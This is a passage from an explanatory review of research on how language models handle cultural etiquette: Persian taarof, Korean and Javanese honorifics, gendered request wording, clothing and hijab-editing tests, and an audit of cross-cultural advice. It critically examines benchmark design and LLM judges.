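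The high scores in the right-hand column don't show that the models identified when taarof was out of place, because a model with no exposure to the custom that responded to everything with thanks would pass most of those scenarios and fail most of the others. A score of 100% isn't a realistic target either. Native speakers gave the expected reply only about 80% of the time, which suggests that some of these situations are matters of judgement.

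In TaarofBench, the models did best on gifts, which were among the hardest topics in NormAd-Eti and XL-SafetyBench. Those two benchmarks test detailed customs, whereas TaarofBench often requires only an initial refusal. Gohari Sadr and colleagues point out that people in China, Japan and Arab countries also refuse gifts at first, so the models had probably seen the custom more often in training. The models did worst on compliments and requests, thanking people warmly for praise when they should have played it down and asking directly for help when they should have hesitated.

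The role-play format also limits what the scores can show about advice, because a chatbot might explain taarof correctly to a tourist who asks about taxi fares but still accept the driver's offer of a free ride when playing the passenger.

### Asking in Persian

Translating the scenarios into Persian raised the models' accuracy where taarof was called for. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, while Llama 3 and Dorna gained 12.8 and 11.0.

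The English prompts already placed the scene in Iran, so the Persian ones can't have helped just by identifying the country. When the researchers removed the mention of Iran from the English prompts, the three larger models did about as well as before, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. The larger models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that they used in Persian but not in English, even when the English prompt mentioned Iran. One possible reason is that people writing in Persian practise taarof, while people writing in English mostly describe it.

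Prompting in the local language can help, but the people who most need advice on taarof, such as travellers, often can't read the answer.

### Polite and still wrong

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by how polite it sounds. It rated 84.5% of them "polite" or "somewhat polite", yet only 41.7% did what taarof requires. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore rated at least somewhat polite despite being wrong by Iranian standards. The reply about the shared lunch, for example, uses friendly, grateful wording but mistakenly says yes.

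General politeness scores are useful for catching rude replies. But training a model to score well on them gives no reason to expect better taarof, and might make it worse by rewarding prompt, enthusiastic thanks. To judge whether a reply is appropriate, a scorer needs information about the situation and what people there would expect, which GPT-4 had when it marked the benchmark.

Even a reply that meets the expectation can do so for a bad reason. The researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user was a man or a woman. All five models scored higher when replying to women, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o (43.6% for women and 30.9% for men) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (46.4% and 32.7%). Some research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women, but in these scenarios the expected behaviour was the same for men and women.

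The models often explained their behaviour with stereotypes. When a woman offered to pay at a restaurant, GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but said it was customary for the man to cover the meal. The prompt had not said that the model was playing a man. In another scenario, it turned down a woman's offer to share her lunch, saying that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". Some non-Iranian participants used similar reasoning, such as that men should carry the heavier bags. If the judge checks only whether the model refuses or insists, such stereotypes can raise its score.

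### Can a model learn taarof?

To find out, the researchers worked with Llama 3 and kept 105 scenarios for testing. They tried putting 12 examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the percentage of appropriate replies on the test scenarios:

| Method | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
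|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6 | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 79.5 | 70.4 |

Preference training brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The model also did slightly better where taarof was out of place, rather than refusing everything, but it replied appropriately in only two more of the 27 cases.

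The gains may partly reflect learning to use stock phrases. In one example that the paper lists as a success, Llama 3 insisted after training on paying for a friend's popcorn at the cinema, saying, "You're a guest in our home." GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and judged the test, so Llama 3 may have learned what GPT-4 classifies as taarof rather than what an Iranian would find natural.

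Some of the expected replies would also be poor advice. In one scenario, a boss invites the team out for sushi, and an employee is allergic to seafood. The documented custom is to keep quiet about dietary needs at first, so the trained model's reply counted as a failure because it mentioned finding a restaurant with non-seafood sushi. A real employee would want to know how to bring up the allergy politely.

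### Speech levels in Korean

Honorifics are easier to score than taarof because they are visible in the grammar. Korean has six styles for addressing a listener, though *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) notes that two of them are becoming less common. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, tested three styles in a benchmark for voice assistants in cars, which researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW developed together. The prompt told the model which style to use. These are the percentages of replies that kept to it, for four of the 11 models. The last row is calculated from all 11 models' scores, because the averages printed in the paper don't match them:

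| Model | Formal polite | Everyday polite | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71 | 81 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 83 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 20 | 72 |
| Average of all 11 | 65 | 47 | 85 |

The models often confused the two polite styles, and a reply failed if even one sentence had the wrong ending. Under that rule, a model that got 90% of its sentences right would pass only about 59% of five-sentence replies. Many of the failures would seem inconsistent to a driver rather than rude. Still, a model that can't follow an explicit instruction about style is unlikely to do better when it has to work out the right style itself.

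The five models from Korean companies averaged 27% on the everyday polite style, compared with 64% for the other six models. Some of the Korean models are fairly small, which may explain part of the gap.

LLM judges had the same difficulty as the models they were judging. On their own, the eight candidate judges agreed with human labels 69% of the time on average, and GPT-5 mini agreed only 48% of the time on the formal style. Jeong and colleagues added a simple program that checks how each sentence ends, since a sentence in the everyday polite style should end in *yo*. Average agreement rose to 94%, and GPT-5 mini's agreement on the formal style rose to 100%. For errors that follow a fixed grammatical pattern, checking against a short list of endings can be more reliable than using a language model as a judge.

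### Speech levels in Javanese

Javanese, which has more than 98 million speakers, has four main honorific levels, from *ngoko*, for equals and people of lower status, to *krama alus*, for people of much higher status. Using the wrong one can seem impolite or awkward, according to *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for 20 Indonesian languages. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise a level and choose one themselves, as speakers must in real conversation.

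The researchers collected 4,024 sentences from a dictionary and textbooks of speech etiquette and asked models to identify each sentence's formality level. GPT-4o was right 53.5% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7%. A much smaller model, trained on most of these sentences and tested on the rest, got 95.7%. Even a program that looked up words in a dictionary got 88.4%, so a system with the right word list can classify most of the sentences mechanically.

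The two best models' scores on this task suggest a bias towards *krama alus*, although Farhansyah and colleagues describe the models as biased towards *ngoko*, which dominates the Javanese text available for training. GPT-4o never chose the second level, *ngoko alus*, and its scores imply that it labelled about 1,650 sentences as *krama alus* when only 601 were. Gemini 1.5 Pro overused that label almost as much. Both models seem to have recognised that a sentence was respectful without being able to tell how respectful it was.

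The bias towards *ngoko* was clearer when models wrote conversations. In each of 160 scenarios, the models received two people's social roles and had to write one line for each person. For instance, a student speaking to a teacher should use *krama alus*, while the teacher may answer in *ngoko*. The seven models tested used the right level in 41% to 49% of the first speakers' lines and 55% to 60% of the second speakers' lines. They wrote mostly in *ngoko*, which would often have the student addressing the teacher like a classmate. Adding guidance on when to use each level didn't consistently help.

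The models also date from 2024, and the small model that scored the conversations makes some mistakes. Still, the results in both languages suggest that models can usually tell casual speech from polite speech but have much more trouble distinguishing between polite forms.

### When the user's own wording changes the reply

The way a user phrases a request can also affect how formal the answer is. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) studies this effect in relation to gender, not nationality. It tests features that earlier research on English associates more with women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely".

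Researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in a style associated with men and a style associated with women. In the first style, a request for a visa cover letter became "Write a cover letter". In the second, the user asked whether the model could possibly help "us" out, if it wasn't too much trouble. The researchers then sent both versions to GPT-4 and three open models.

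Requests with the woman-associated features generally got simpler replies, with shorter words and easier sentences. The effect was most consistent for emails. The researchers reported formality only for GPT-4, using a score that rises with the share of nouns and similar words:

| Type of document | Woman-associated request | Man-associated request |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Job application | 66.0 | 67.7 |
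| Resignation letter | 59.7 | 61.0 |

The differences for emails and job applications are statistically significant but small. The paper gives conflicting results on whether the difference for resignation letters is significant, and there were only 27 of those requests.

Van Koevering and Field argue that the models weren't just copying the user's style, because the formality of the request explained at most 8% of the variation in the formality of the replies. But emails vary in formality for many other reasons, including their subject, so a low percentage doesn't rule out copying. The two versions of the email requests differed by about 15 points on the same scale, so a model that copied a fifth of that difference would produce the whole gap in the table.

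An example in the paper suggests another possible cause. When asked to write an email "together", a model began with a chatty paragraph about being happy to help, then gave its draft. The researchers appear to have scored whole replies, so an opening like this could lower the formality score even if the draft were just as formal.

The rewritten requests were also somewhat artificial. People rated the woman-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the man-associated ones and 4.37 for real requests. Few people use so many hedges and tag questions at once, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

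In Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), Van Koevering says that an AI judge preferred the replies to the man-associated requests "most of the time". But in the paper, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents and rated the writer of the man-associated document more competent in 25 pairs, the other writer in 11, and neither in 67 (two answers were unusable). No human readers compared the documents, so it's unclear whether colleagues would notice the difference.

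Van Koevering also told *Human Resources Director* that British spelling or slang might have a similar effect. If so, users could get different drafts because of where they learned English, even if they never mention a country. The study didn't test this. It did find that asking the model to sign off with a typically male or female name had virtually no effect on the reply, so an auditor who changed only the name would have missed the effect of the wording.

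## What do models say about clothes and hair?

Researchers have tested chatbots' advice about clothes much less than their advice about words and gifts. There seems to be no large audit of what chatbots tell people to wear to interviews, funerals, weddings or places of worship. Broader benchmarks include some questions about dress. Madhusudan and colleagues asked about brides' outfits in each region of India, and Borah and colleagues included a question about a visitor's headscarf in Afghanistan. Most of the other evidence comes from pictures.

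Lamia and Mim (2025), in *Transforming Fashion with AI*, came closest to testing everyday advice, though with a single prompt. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and a specialised fashion AI for a comfortable, attractive outfit for Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan, in summer. They thought all the suggestions were good and preferred the fashion AI's because it covered men's, women's and unisex clothes. But they didn't score the answers systematically, and the prompt didn't name a country. Families in Dhaka and Jakarta wear different clothes for Eid, so it would be useful to know which country's clothes each model suggested.

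In a separate test with photographs of clothes, ChatGPT identified basic features such as fabric and colour about 80% of the time, but details such as buttons, necklines and sleeves only about 55% of the time. Someone who uploads a photo of an outfit and asks whether it's modest enough for a mosque needs the model to identify the neckline and sleeves correctly.

### Questions about a photograph

*Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROSS, a benchmark that tests how models answer questions about pictures. It covers shopping, meals and outdoor activities in 16 countries. Most of its customs come from CASA, an earlier benchmark for web agents by some of the same researchers.

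The text of each question looks harmless without the picture. In one, the user wants a housewarming present for a colleague in Iran who likes things made of glass, and asks where to buy the items shown. The picture shows wine glasses, and alcohol is illegal in Iran. The researchers wrote such questions by choosing an object linked to a custom, finding a photograph of it and wording the request without naming the object.

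The benchmark started with 321 pairs of pictures and questions. GPT-4o then wrote two more English versions of each question and translated the original into a local language, which brought the total to 1,284 pairs. Every custom therefore comes up at least four times, so the benchmark covers far fewer customs than the total suggests.

GPT-4o also acts as the judge. Given the custom, it scores each reply 0 or 1 on four measures. Awareness means recognising the custom, as in CASA. Education here means explaining the custom's meaning or origin, compliance means not recommending anything that breaks it, and helpfulness means giving practical advice that respects it.

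The researchers tested 15 models, some of them at several reasoning settings, which is how the paper arrives at a total of 21. The table gives percentages for six models on the English questions in the larger of the benchmark's two parts:

| Model | Awareness | Education | Compliance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 37.7 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7 | 19.3 | 46.5 | 43.8 |
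| o1 (high reasoning) | 30.1 | 7.1 | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.1 | 2.9 | 28.0 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | 2.1 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2.9 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 9.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all four measures. The paper's abstract lists the model's compliance as 37.73%, but that is its education score. In the smaller part, which includes regional customs, Gemini's awareness fell to 40.3%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

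A very small Qwen model matched GPT-4o on compliance but noticed hardly any of the problems. Qiu and colleagues found that it often failed to recognise what was in the picture, and so didn't recommend the wrong thing. A larger Qwen model did the same when a user asked where to buy the skirt in a photograph to use as a beach towel in Indonesia. The skirt was a sarong, which by custom is not used as a towel. Qwen replied that the picture showed a pattern, not a skirt, and suggested markets that sell traditional beach towels. The judge gave it a point for compliance, but a human reviewer removed it. A compliance score therefore means little unless the awareness score is similar.

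Most models did worse in the local language. Gemini 2.5 Pro's awareness fell from 61.8% to 50.4%. In contrast, asking in Persian had improved models' handling of taarof. Poor machine translations may explain the drop. Models may also be less likely to explain Japanese customs to someone who writes in Japanese, which would be sensible, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on Saudi Arabia, Japan and Nigeria and worst on Mexico, France and Indonesia. Some of these results are based on few customs, since only 9 of the 321 original pairs are about France and 11 about Nigeria.

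Qiu and colleagues classify some of the customs as dress codes but don't report separate scores for them, so CROSS can't show whether models do better or worse on clothes than on food or gifts. A few of the published examples are about clothes. In one, a user wanted to give a Moroccan friend the most expensive shoes in a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer identified the shoes as pigskin, which many Muslims avoid, and scored 1 on every measure. The label in the picture named the material, so this was easier than recognising a garment by sight. The answer also included a warning that the shoes might offend "regardless of how strictly observant your friend is", although the friend might not be Muslim.

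### The black kimono

In another example, a user wants a black outfit for a costume party in Japan and asks where to buy the one the woman in the photograph is wearing. The relevant custom is that people in Japan wear funeral attire only for mourning. GPT-4o replied that it couldn't identify people's clothing in images, then listed places to buy or rent a black kimono, including department stores and flea markets. It scored 0 on all four measures.

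That score is fair if the photograph shows mourning dress, as Qiu and colleagues say it does. A guest dressed for a funeral could easily upset people at a party, and GPT-4o gave no warning.

The judge's reasons are less sound, because its explanations treat black kimonos in general as funeral clothes, a broader rule than the custom it was given. At Japanese weddings, the mothers of the bride and groom traditionally wear a formal black kimono with a pattern near the hem. A good adviser would explain how to tell this kimono from one worn to funerals. It would be wrong to tell the user to wear a black kimono only to funerals, but this judge would probably give that reply full marks for awareness and compliance.

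Qiu and colleagues present this as a case where the judge and the human reviewers agreed perfectly. They say the reviewers also checked the judge's explanations, so the reviewers evidently did not object to the generalisation. In a sample of 100 replies, correlations between the judge's scores and human scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, depending on the model and the measure. Agreement like this shows that the judge applies the stated custom much as people do, but it does not show that the judge describes the custom accurately.

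### Training a model to notice

The researchers then tried to improve GPT-4o by training it further on an existing set of multiple-choice questions about pictures from different cultures. This helped when the questions came from the 16 countries in CROSS, but made little or no difference when they came from other countries.

A different kind of example worked much better. GPT-4o wrote short scenarios in which somebody unknowingly breaks a custom, and sample replies that recognised the custom, explained it and gave suitable advice. After supervised fine-tuning on about 1,100 of these examples, GPT-4o's awareness rose from 20.3% to 80.4% and its compliance from 25.6% to 80.8%. Gains ranged from 37 to 60 percentage points, whether or not the examples came from the countries in the test.

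Because training on other countries' customs helped so much, it probably taught GPT-4o to look for cultural problems more than it taught new facts. This fits the evidence that models often fail to use information they already have. But every question in CROSS contains a breach, as in XL-SafetyBench, so a model that warned about everything would also score well. GPT-4o also wrote the training replies to satisfy the same four measures it later applied as the judge, which could have inflated the gains.

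The training lowered GPT-4o's score on MMMU, a general test of reasoning about pictures, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. Direct preference optimisation, the method that worked best for taarof, lowered the score by just 1.1 points when the examples came from the countries in CROSS, but raised awareness to only 46.2%. Two small open models hardly improved with either method. Qiu and colleagues think these models had too little cultural knowledge to begin with.

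### Who looks professional?

People also ask chatbots which photo to use for a job application. Janice Gassam Asare, an organisational psychologist, tested something similar in *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles. The Results Surprised Me*. She used ChatGPT to generate four pictures of a Black woman, with long straight hair, a big afro, long braids and a very short afro. She also generated four of a white woman, with long straight hair, a pixie cut, long curls and a bob. Both women were in their late thirties, wore a white shirt and sat in front of a grey wall.

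Asare ran the pictures through two image-recognition services, Clarifai and Amazon Rekognition. She also asked Claude which picture of each woman looked most professional and which looked most intelligent. For the Black woman, Claude rated the straight hair as most professional and the short afro as most intelligent. For the white woman, it rated the pixie cut and the bob highest on both, and marked down the curls as less structured. The braids were the Black woman's only hairstyle that the recognition services didn't tag with words related to intelligence, although Claude rated them positively.

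The test used pictures of two imaginary women, and Asare doesn't mention repeating the questions. Asking which picture looks "most professional" also forces a choice, however small the difference. She writes that straight hair got the highest professionalism ratings from all three tools, but describes asking only Claude about professionalism. She also found that face-comparison software gave the pictures with the big afro and the short afro a similarity of 0%, and concludes that such software may fail to recognise Black women who change their hair. But the pictures of the white woman with long hair and with a bob also got 0%, and the image generator may have altered the faces along with the hair.

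There is better evidence of this bias in people than in models. *Research Suggests Bias Against Natural Hair Limits Job Opportunities for Black Women*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments by Christy Zhou Koval and Ashleigh Shelby Rosette in which participants of different races played recruiters. The participants rated Black women with natural hair as less professional and less competent, and recommended them for interviews less often, than Black women with straightened hair or white women with curly or straight hair.

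In one experiment, one group assessed a Black candidate with natural hair and another assessed the same candidate with straight hair, so nobody had to rank the two hairstyles as Claude did. The group that saw straight hair rated her as more professional. Participants penalised natural hair when the job was in consulting, but hair made no difference when the job was at an advertising agency.

Claude's preference for straight hair matches the human results, and a model could pick up this bias from what people write. Asare's test can't show how strong or consistent the preference is, or whether it affects Black women more than white women, whose curls Claude also marked down. Claude's answer is also ambiguous, because someone choosing a photo for an application wants to know how recruiters will react, and "the one with straight hair" may accurately predict their prejudice. It becomes bad advice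 if the model presents that prejudice as a fact about her hair, or gives the same answer for an advertising agency as for a consulting firm.

Clothes have been easier to study on a large scale. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, generated pictures of 500 imaginary people and changed one feature at a time, such as their glasses or clothes. Six small open models then chose between 25 pairs of words for each picture, such as "competent" and "incompetent". The table shows how much each outfit changed the chance of the model choosing the favourable word, in percentage points:

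| Clothes | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | +8.5 | +12.6 | +16.3 |
| Smart casual | +8.2 | +12.6 | +17.3 |
| Casual | +2.1 | +5.4 | +9.7 |
| Streetwear | −6.7 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| Worn or distressed | −17.4 | −17.3 | −14.8 |

The pictures of outfits show the whole body, while the originals show only the head and shoulders, so it's safer to compare outfits with each other than with the originals. Business clothes scored 6 to 7 points higher than casual ones in every age group. Across all changes in appearance, the models' choices shifted most on whether a person was stylish or wealthy and hardly at all on whether they were honest or loyal.

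All the outfits were Western styles, with no sari, agbada or abaya. Kolli and colleagues had also planned to include afros, braids and headscarves, but left them out of the scoring, while keeping mohawks, when they cut the number of pictures to save computing time. The study therefore shows that these models favour business clothes over streetwear, but not how they rate a candidate in traditional dress or a headscarf.

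### Removing head coverings

Some image tools remove religious clothing without being asked. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, a letter to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, Moazzam (2026) reports uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid services that generate portraits and other images. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes with a distorted or partial covering. *AI Headshot Apps Removed Her Hijab*, a notice about an article on Moazzam's research, instead says that more than 25 tools were tested and all of them removed it.

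The letter doesn't name the services or say how many photographs Moazzam used, so other researchers can't repeat the test from it. Still, such a lopsided result is unlikely to be due to chance. Moazzam suggests that the training data may include too few women in hijabs. The services' purpose could also contribute, since a tool that turns selfies into business portraits may have learned from portraits in which nearly everyone's hair is visible.

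In October 2026, *The Guardian* tested whether chatbots would remove religious dress from pictures when asked. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), the reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did so. Gemini refused at first, but uncovered the woman's hair when asked to make her look more "western". Claude, which doesn't edit images, said it wouldn't make the change even if it could. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

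Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) explains why the newspaper ran the test. Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament, had posted a picture of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It was unclear which software, if any, he had used.

A few requests about a few pictures can't show how often chatbots make such edits. The most informative result is that both ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing the dress would expose her body, whereas removing a hijab only changed a head covering. Both systems therefore applied some standard of modesty, but it didn't include hair, which a woman who wears a hijab has chosen to keep private. Gemini's edit was a different mistake, since many women in Western countries wear hijabs.

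These results are about pictures, and written advice may be better. A chatbot that removes a hijab from a picture could still give sensible suggestions to a woman who asks what to wear with hers to an interview. In writing, it can suggest several outfits or ask what she prefers, whereas a picture has to show one outfit.

### Clothes that look like costumes

Image generators can also dress people too traditionally. For *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), researchers generated 312 pictures of people, breakfasts, birthday parties and other subjects in eight countries. Researchers from those countries rated the pictures and discussed them with 16 other people from the same places.

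The groups from Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda repeatedly complained that the clothes were too heavily patterned, excessive or unlike what people of that age or region now wear. The Pakistani group said that the shalwar kameez, a tunic with loose trousers, looked like a theatrical version of the real thing. One Kazakh outfit mixed in Uzbek and Russian elements.

Some mistakes were obvious only to people who lived close to the custom. One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only German-speaking Swiss evaluator gave it the lowest score for coherence, while two French-speaking ones gave it 4 and 5 out of 5. Members of the same group also often disagreed on other questions. For example, a Nigerian man was very satisfied with a picture that a Nigerian woman found demeaning. Because the study had so few people per country, it is more useful for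 identifying kinds of mistakes than for measuring how common they are.

The prompts may have made the costumes more likely. A woman in jeans and a T-shirt would be an accurate "person in Nigeria", but nothing about her would show where she was. Patterned fabric makes it easier to see that the picture matches the prompt.

Language models have produced similar portrayals in text. For *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of imaginary people. GPT-4 dressed a Middle Eastern person in "intricate, colorful fabrics" and gave a Black woman hair that was "a riot of textured coils". A white man's description mentioned his pale skin and his sunscreen. The models' descriptions of Black and white people contained more words from lists of stereotypes than descriptions written by humans did.

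Those models are now old, but a list in *GeoBiaset* (2026) has a similar slant. The benchmark measures bias when models guess where a photograph was taken. To vary people's clothes, it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate typical garments for each ethnic group. White men got suits, jeans, chinos and a tuxedo. Middle Eastern men got eight kinds of traditional dress, including the mainly South Asian shalwar kameez, and no jeans. Black men got a suit and a hoodie as well as an agbada and a dashiki. The list was edited, so Claude may not have generated all of it, and asking for "typical" clothes invites stereotypes.

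The list combines two opposite errors that could also affect advice. One is treating Western business dress as neutral, so that a suit is just clothing while an agbada is ethnic clothing. The other is putting people in costume because of their nationality. Cheng and colleagues use a term from linguistics, "markedness", for the thinking behind both errors. People tend to leave the default group unlabelled and label everyone else by how they differ from it.

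Suppose a Nigerian accountant asks what to wear to a job interview. Recommending a suit isn't necessarily biased, since people wear suits to interviews in much of the world, including Lagos. But it would be biased to call a well-cut tunic and matching trousers unprofessional at a firm where the partners wear them. It would be just as mistaken to recommend an agbada for an interview in Frankfurt because he is Nigerian. A model could make both errors with the same person, insisting on a suit when he doesn't mention his nationality and suggesting an agbada when he does.

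## When does adapting advice to a user's culture become stereotyping?

Recommending a sari for a wedding is reasonable adaptation if the user is a woman in Delhi who says nothing about her tastes. Similarly, human raters in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) had to look for "generalized, clichéd, exaggerated, or reductive" associations and could not count a cultural detail as a stereotype just because it was there.

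### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A model can improve its score on a cultural test by ignoring individuals. Suppose seven out of ten people in a country like strangers to use their title and three hate it. A model that uses titles with everyone is right 70% of the time, while one that guesses at random is right half the time. The first model seems better adapted, but it's wrong about everyone who differs from the majority.

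*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tests of seven models, including GPT-5.1, on the World Values Survey. Demographic profiles of users made most of the models more accurate, but also pulled their answers towards the average for each group. The most accurate models made individuals look far more alike than real people are, and within a model family, larger models did this more. A chatbot that stores a profile of its user could likewise become more accurate overall when it advises on manners, but miss more of the ways individuals differ from their group.

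Some of the loss is visible only across many answers. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) examined how models adapt maths problems to different regions by changing the names, foods and places. The variety of cultural references fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, most clearly in personal names. A textbook in which every boy is called Ahmed is a problem even if each exercise is fine on its own.

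### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Other researchers worry that models adapt too little. An audit from April 2026 put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. The dilemmas include whether to marry someone the user's family has chosen, whether to object to a manager's decision, and whether to see a therapist against the family's wishes. These are more serious than questions about table manners, but they involve the same conflict between what a person wants and what others expect.

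Four conditions separate the effect of language from that of a country cue:

| Condition | Language of the prompt | "I am from..." | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | United States only |
| 2 | Local language | No | The other nine |
| 3 | Local language | Yes | The other nine |
| 4 | English | Yes | The other nine |

That makes 28 versions of each dilemma, and 840 answers from the three models. Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The auditor then subtracted an "anchor" meant to represent where the country's people stand on the same scale.

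In the audit's worked example, a newly married woman in India doesn't want to give up her career, though her husband and both families expect her to. The advice scored 3.9 and the anchor was 2.08, so the gap was +1.82. (The audit's full list of anchors gives 1.00 for this item, which would make the gap 2.9.)

Over all 840 answers, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The audit highlights Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82) as having the largest gaps, but its own averages put Russia, China and Brazil ahead of India. The gaps below are calculated from those averages and can differ from the audit's by a few hundredths:

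| Country | Average score of the advice | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The models' advice to Americans was also more individualist than the American anchor, which complicates the idea that the models simply export American values. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V3, also scored the advice about 4.6 out of 5 for favouring personal autonomy and 2.8 for favouring family obligation. But the users in these dilemmas mostly say what they want, such as "I do not want to give up my career", so some of this apparent individualism may just be the models responding to what users say.

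Naming the country had more effect than changing the language. The average score was 4.23 in the American baseline, 3.94 in the local language with no country named, and 3.71 in English with the country named. There were exceptions. Using Hindi without naming a country lowered the score to 3.15, perhaps because formal Hindi sounds more deferential, and naming Germany in English raised it to 4.40.

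The audit concludes that the local language makes Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and that GPT-5.4 responds only to the country cue. Its published effect sizes do not match this conclusion. Compared with the American baseline, all three models gave less individualist advice in the local language. Gemini changed most (0.75 standard deviations), while the changes for Claude (0.39) and GPT-5.4 (0.32) were too small to rule out chance. The audit's conclusion may rest on a comparison between other conditions. The baseline also has only ten answers per model.

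### What the audit compared the advice with

Each anchor comes from a single question in the World Values Survey, which is a lot to ask of one question. It's also the wrong question for eight of the ten dilemmas, according to the list of codes that the World Values Survey (2023) publishes:

| Dilemmas | Topic according to the audit | What the survey asks under that code |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
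| Wife's career | Women's careers | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Therapy, religious event | Religion | Importance of religion in life |

The mistake seems to affect the numbers as well as the labels. Mexico's "authority" anchor is 5.00, the most individualist possible, and the American anchor is 4.10. In the World Values Survey, 54% of Mexican respondents and 31% of American respondents had no confidence at all in the government, so the anchors fit the question about government.

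This undermines the audit's finding about work. The models gave more deferential advice about challenging a manager than the anchors predicted. The auditor suggests the models learned to "stay professional" from workplace texts. That is possible, but people who distrust their president may still defer to their manager.

The survey anchors and the judge's scores are also on different scales. According to the audit, 5.00 marks the top of the survey's response scale, but a country could reach that only if everyone gave the same answer. The American answers about government would come to about 3.6 on a plain 1-to-5 scale, not 4.10. The auditor evidently stretched the differences between countries, so subtracting an anchor from a judge's score has no clear meaning.

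The judges add more noise. Their scores correlated at 0.575, so the scores shared only about a third of their variation. The judges saw the advice and the user's country, but not the dilemma. Knowing the country could have biased them, though an accidental check suggests any bias was small. Nigeria's local-language prompts were in English and named no country, so they were identical to the American ones. The advice scored 4.17 when the judges were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American.

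Without the anchors, the audit still shows that these models' advice leans individualist on the judges' scale, averaging about 3.8, where 3 is balanced. It can't show how far the advice is from what people in each country think.

### A stereotype of Japan?

Japan was the only country whose users got advice less individualist than the anchor. The auditor attributes this to the models repeating an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

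The anchor is a much more likely cause. The models' advice to Japanese users scored 3.68, almost the same as their advice to Chinese users (3.65), yet the gap was −0.43 for Japan and +1.15 for China, so the difference must come from the anchors. Japan's anchor is higher than the United States'. Four of Japan's ten anchors are 5.00. Two of these are labelled "divorce", but they reflect the 81% of Japanese people in the World Values Survey who said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. The other two reflect how little importance people attach to religion, which is weak evidence of whether they would defy their family to see a therapist.

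The auditor repeated the analysis without the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, and the gap grew slightly, to −0.48. This doesn't resolve the problem with the result, because the analysis still included the anchors for religion, government and business executives.

The models may still stereotype Japan. Naming it in an English prompt lowered the average score to 3.50, the same as naming China or Mexico. This could be a coincidence, or the models could be making one generic adjustment for foreign users. To find out, researchers would need to ask people in Japan what they would advise in the same dilemmas.

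### Custom against preference

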